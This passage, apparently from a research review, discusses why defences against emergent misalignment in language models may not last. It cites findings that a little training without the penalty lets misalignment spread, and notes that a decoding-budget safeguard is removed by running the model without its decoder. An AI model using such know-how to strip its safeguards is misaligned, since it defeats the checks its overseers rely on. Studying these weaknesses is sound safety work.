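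Even the protection against emergent misalignment may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and co-authors that a small amount of further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread to other subjects. A decoding budget has a similar weakness, since anyone who can run the model without the decoder that enforces the budget can remove the protection.
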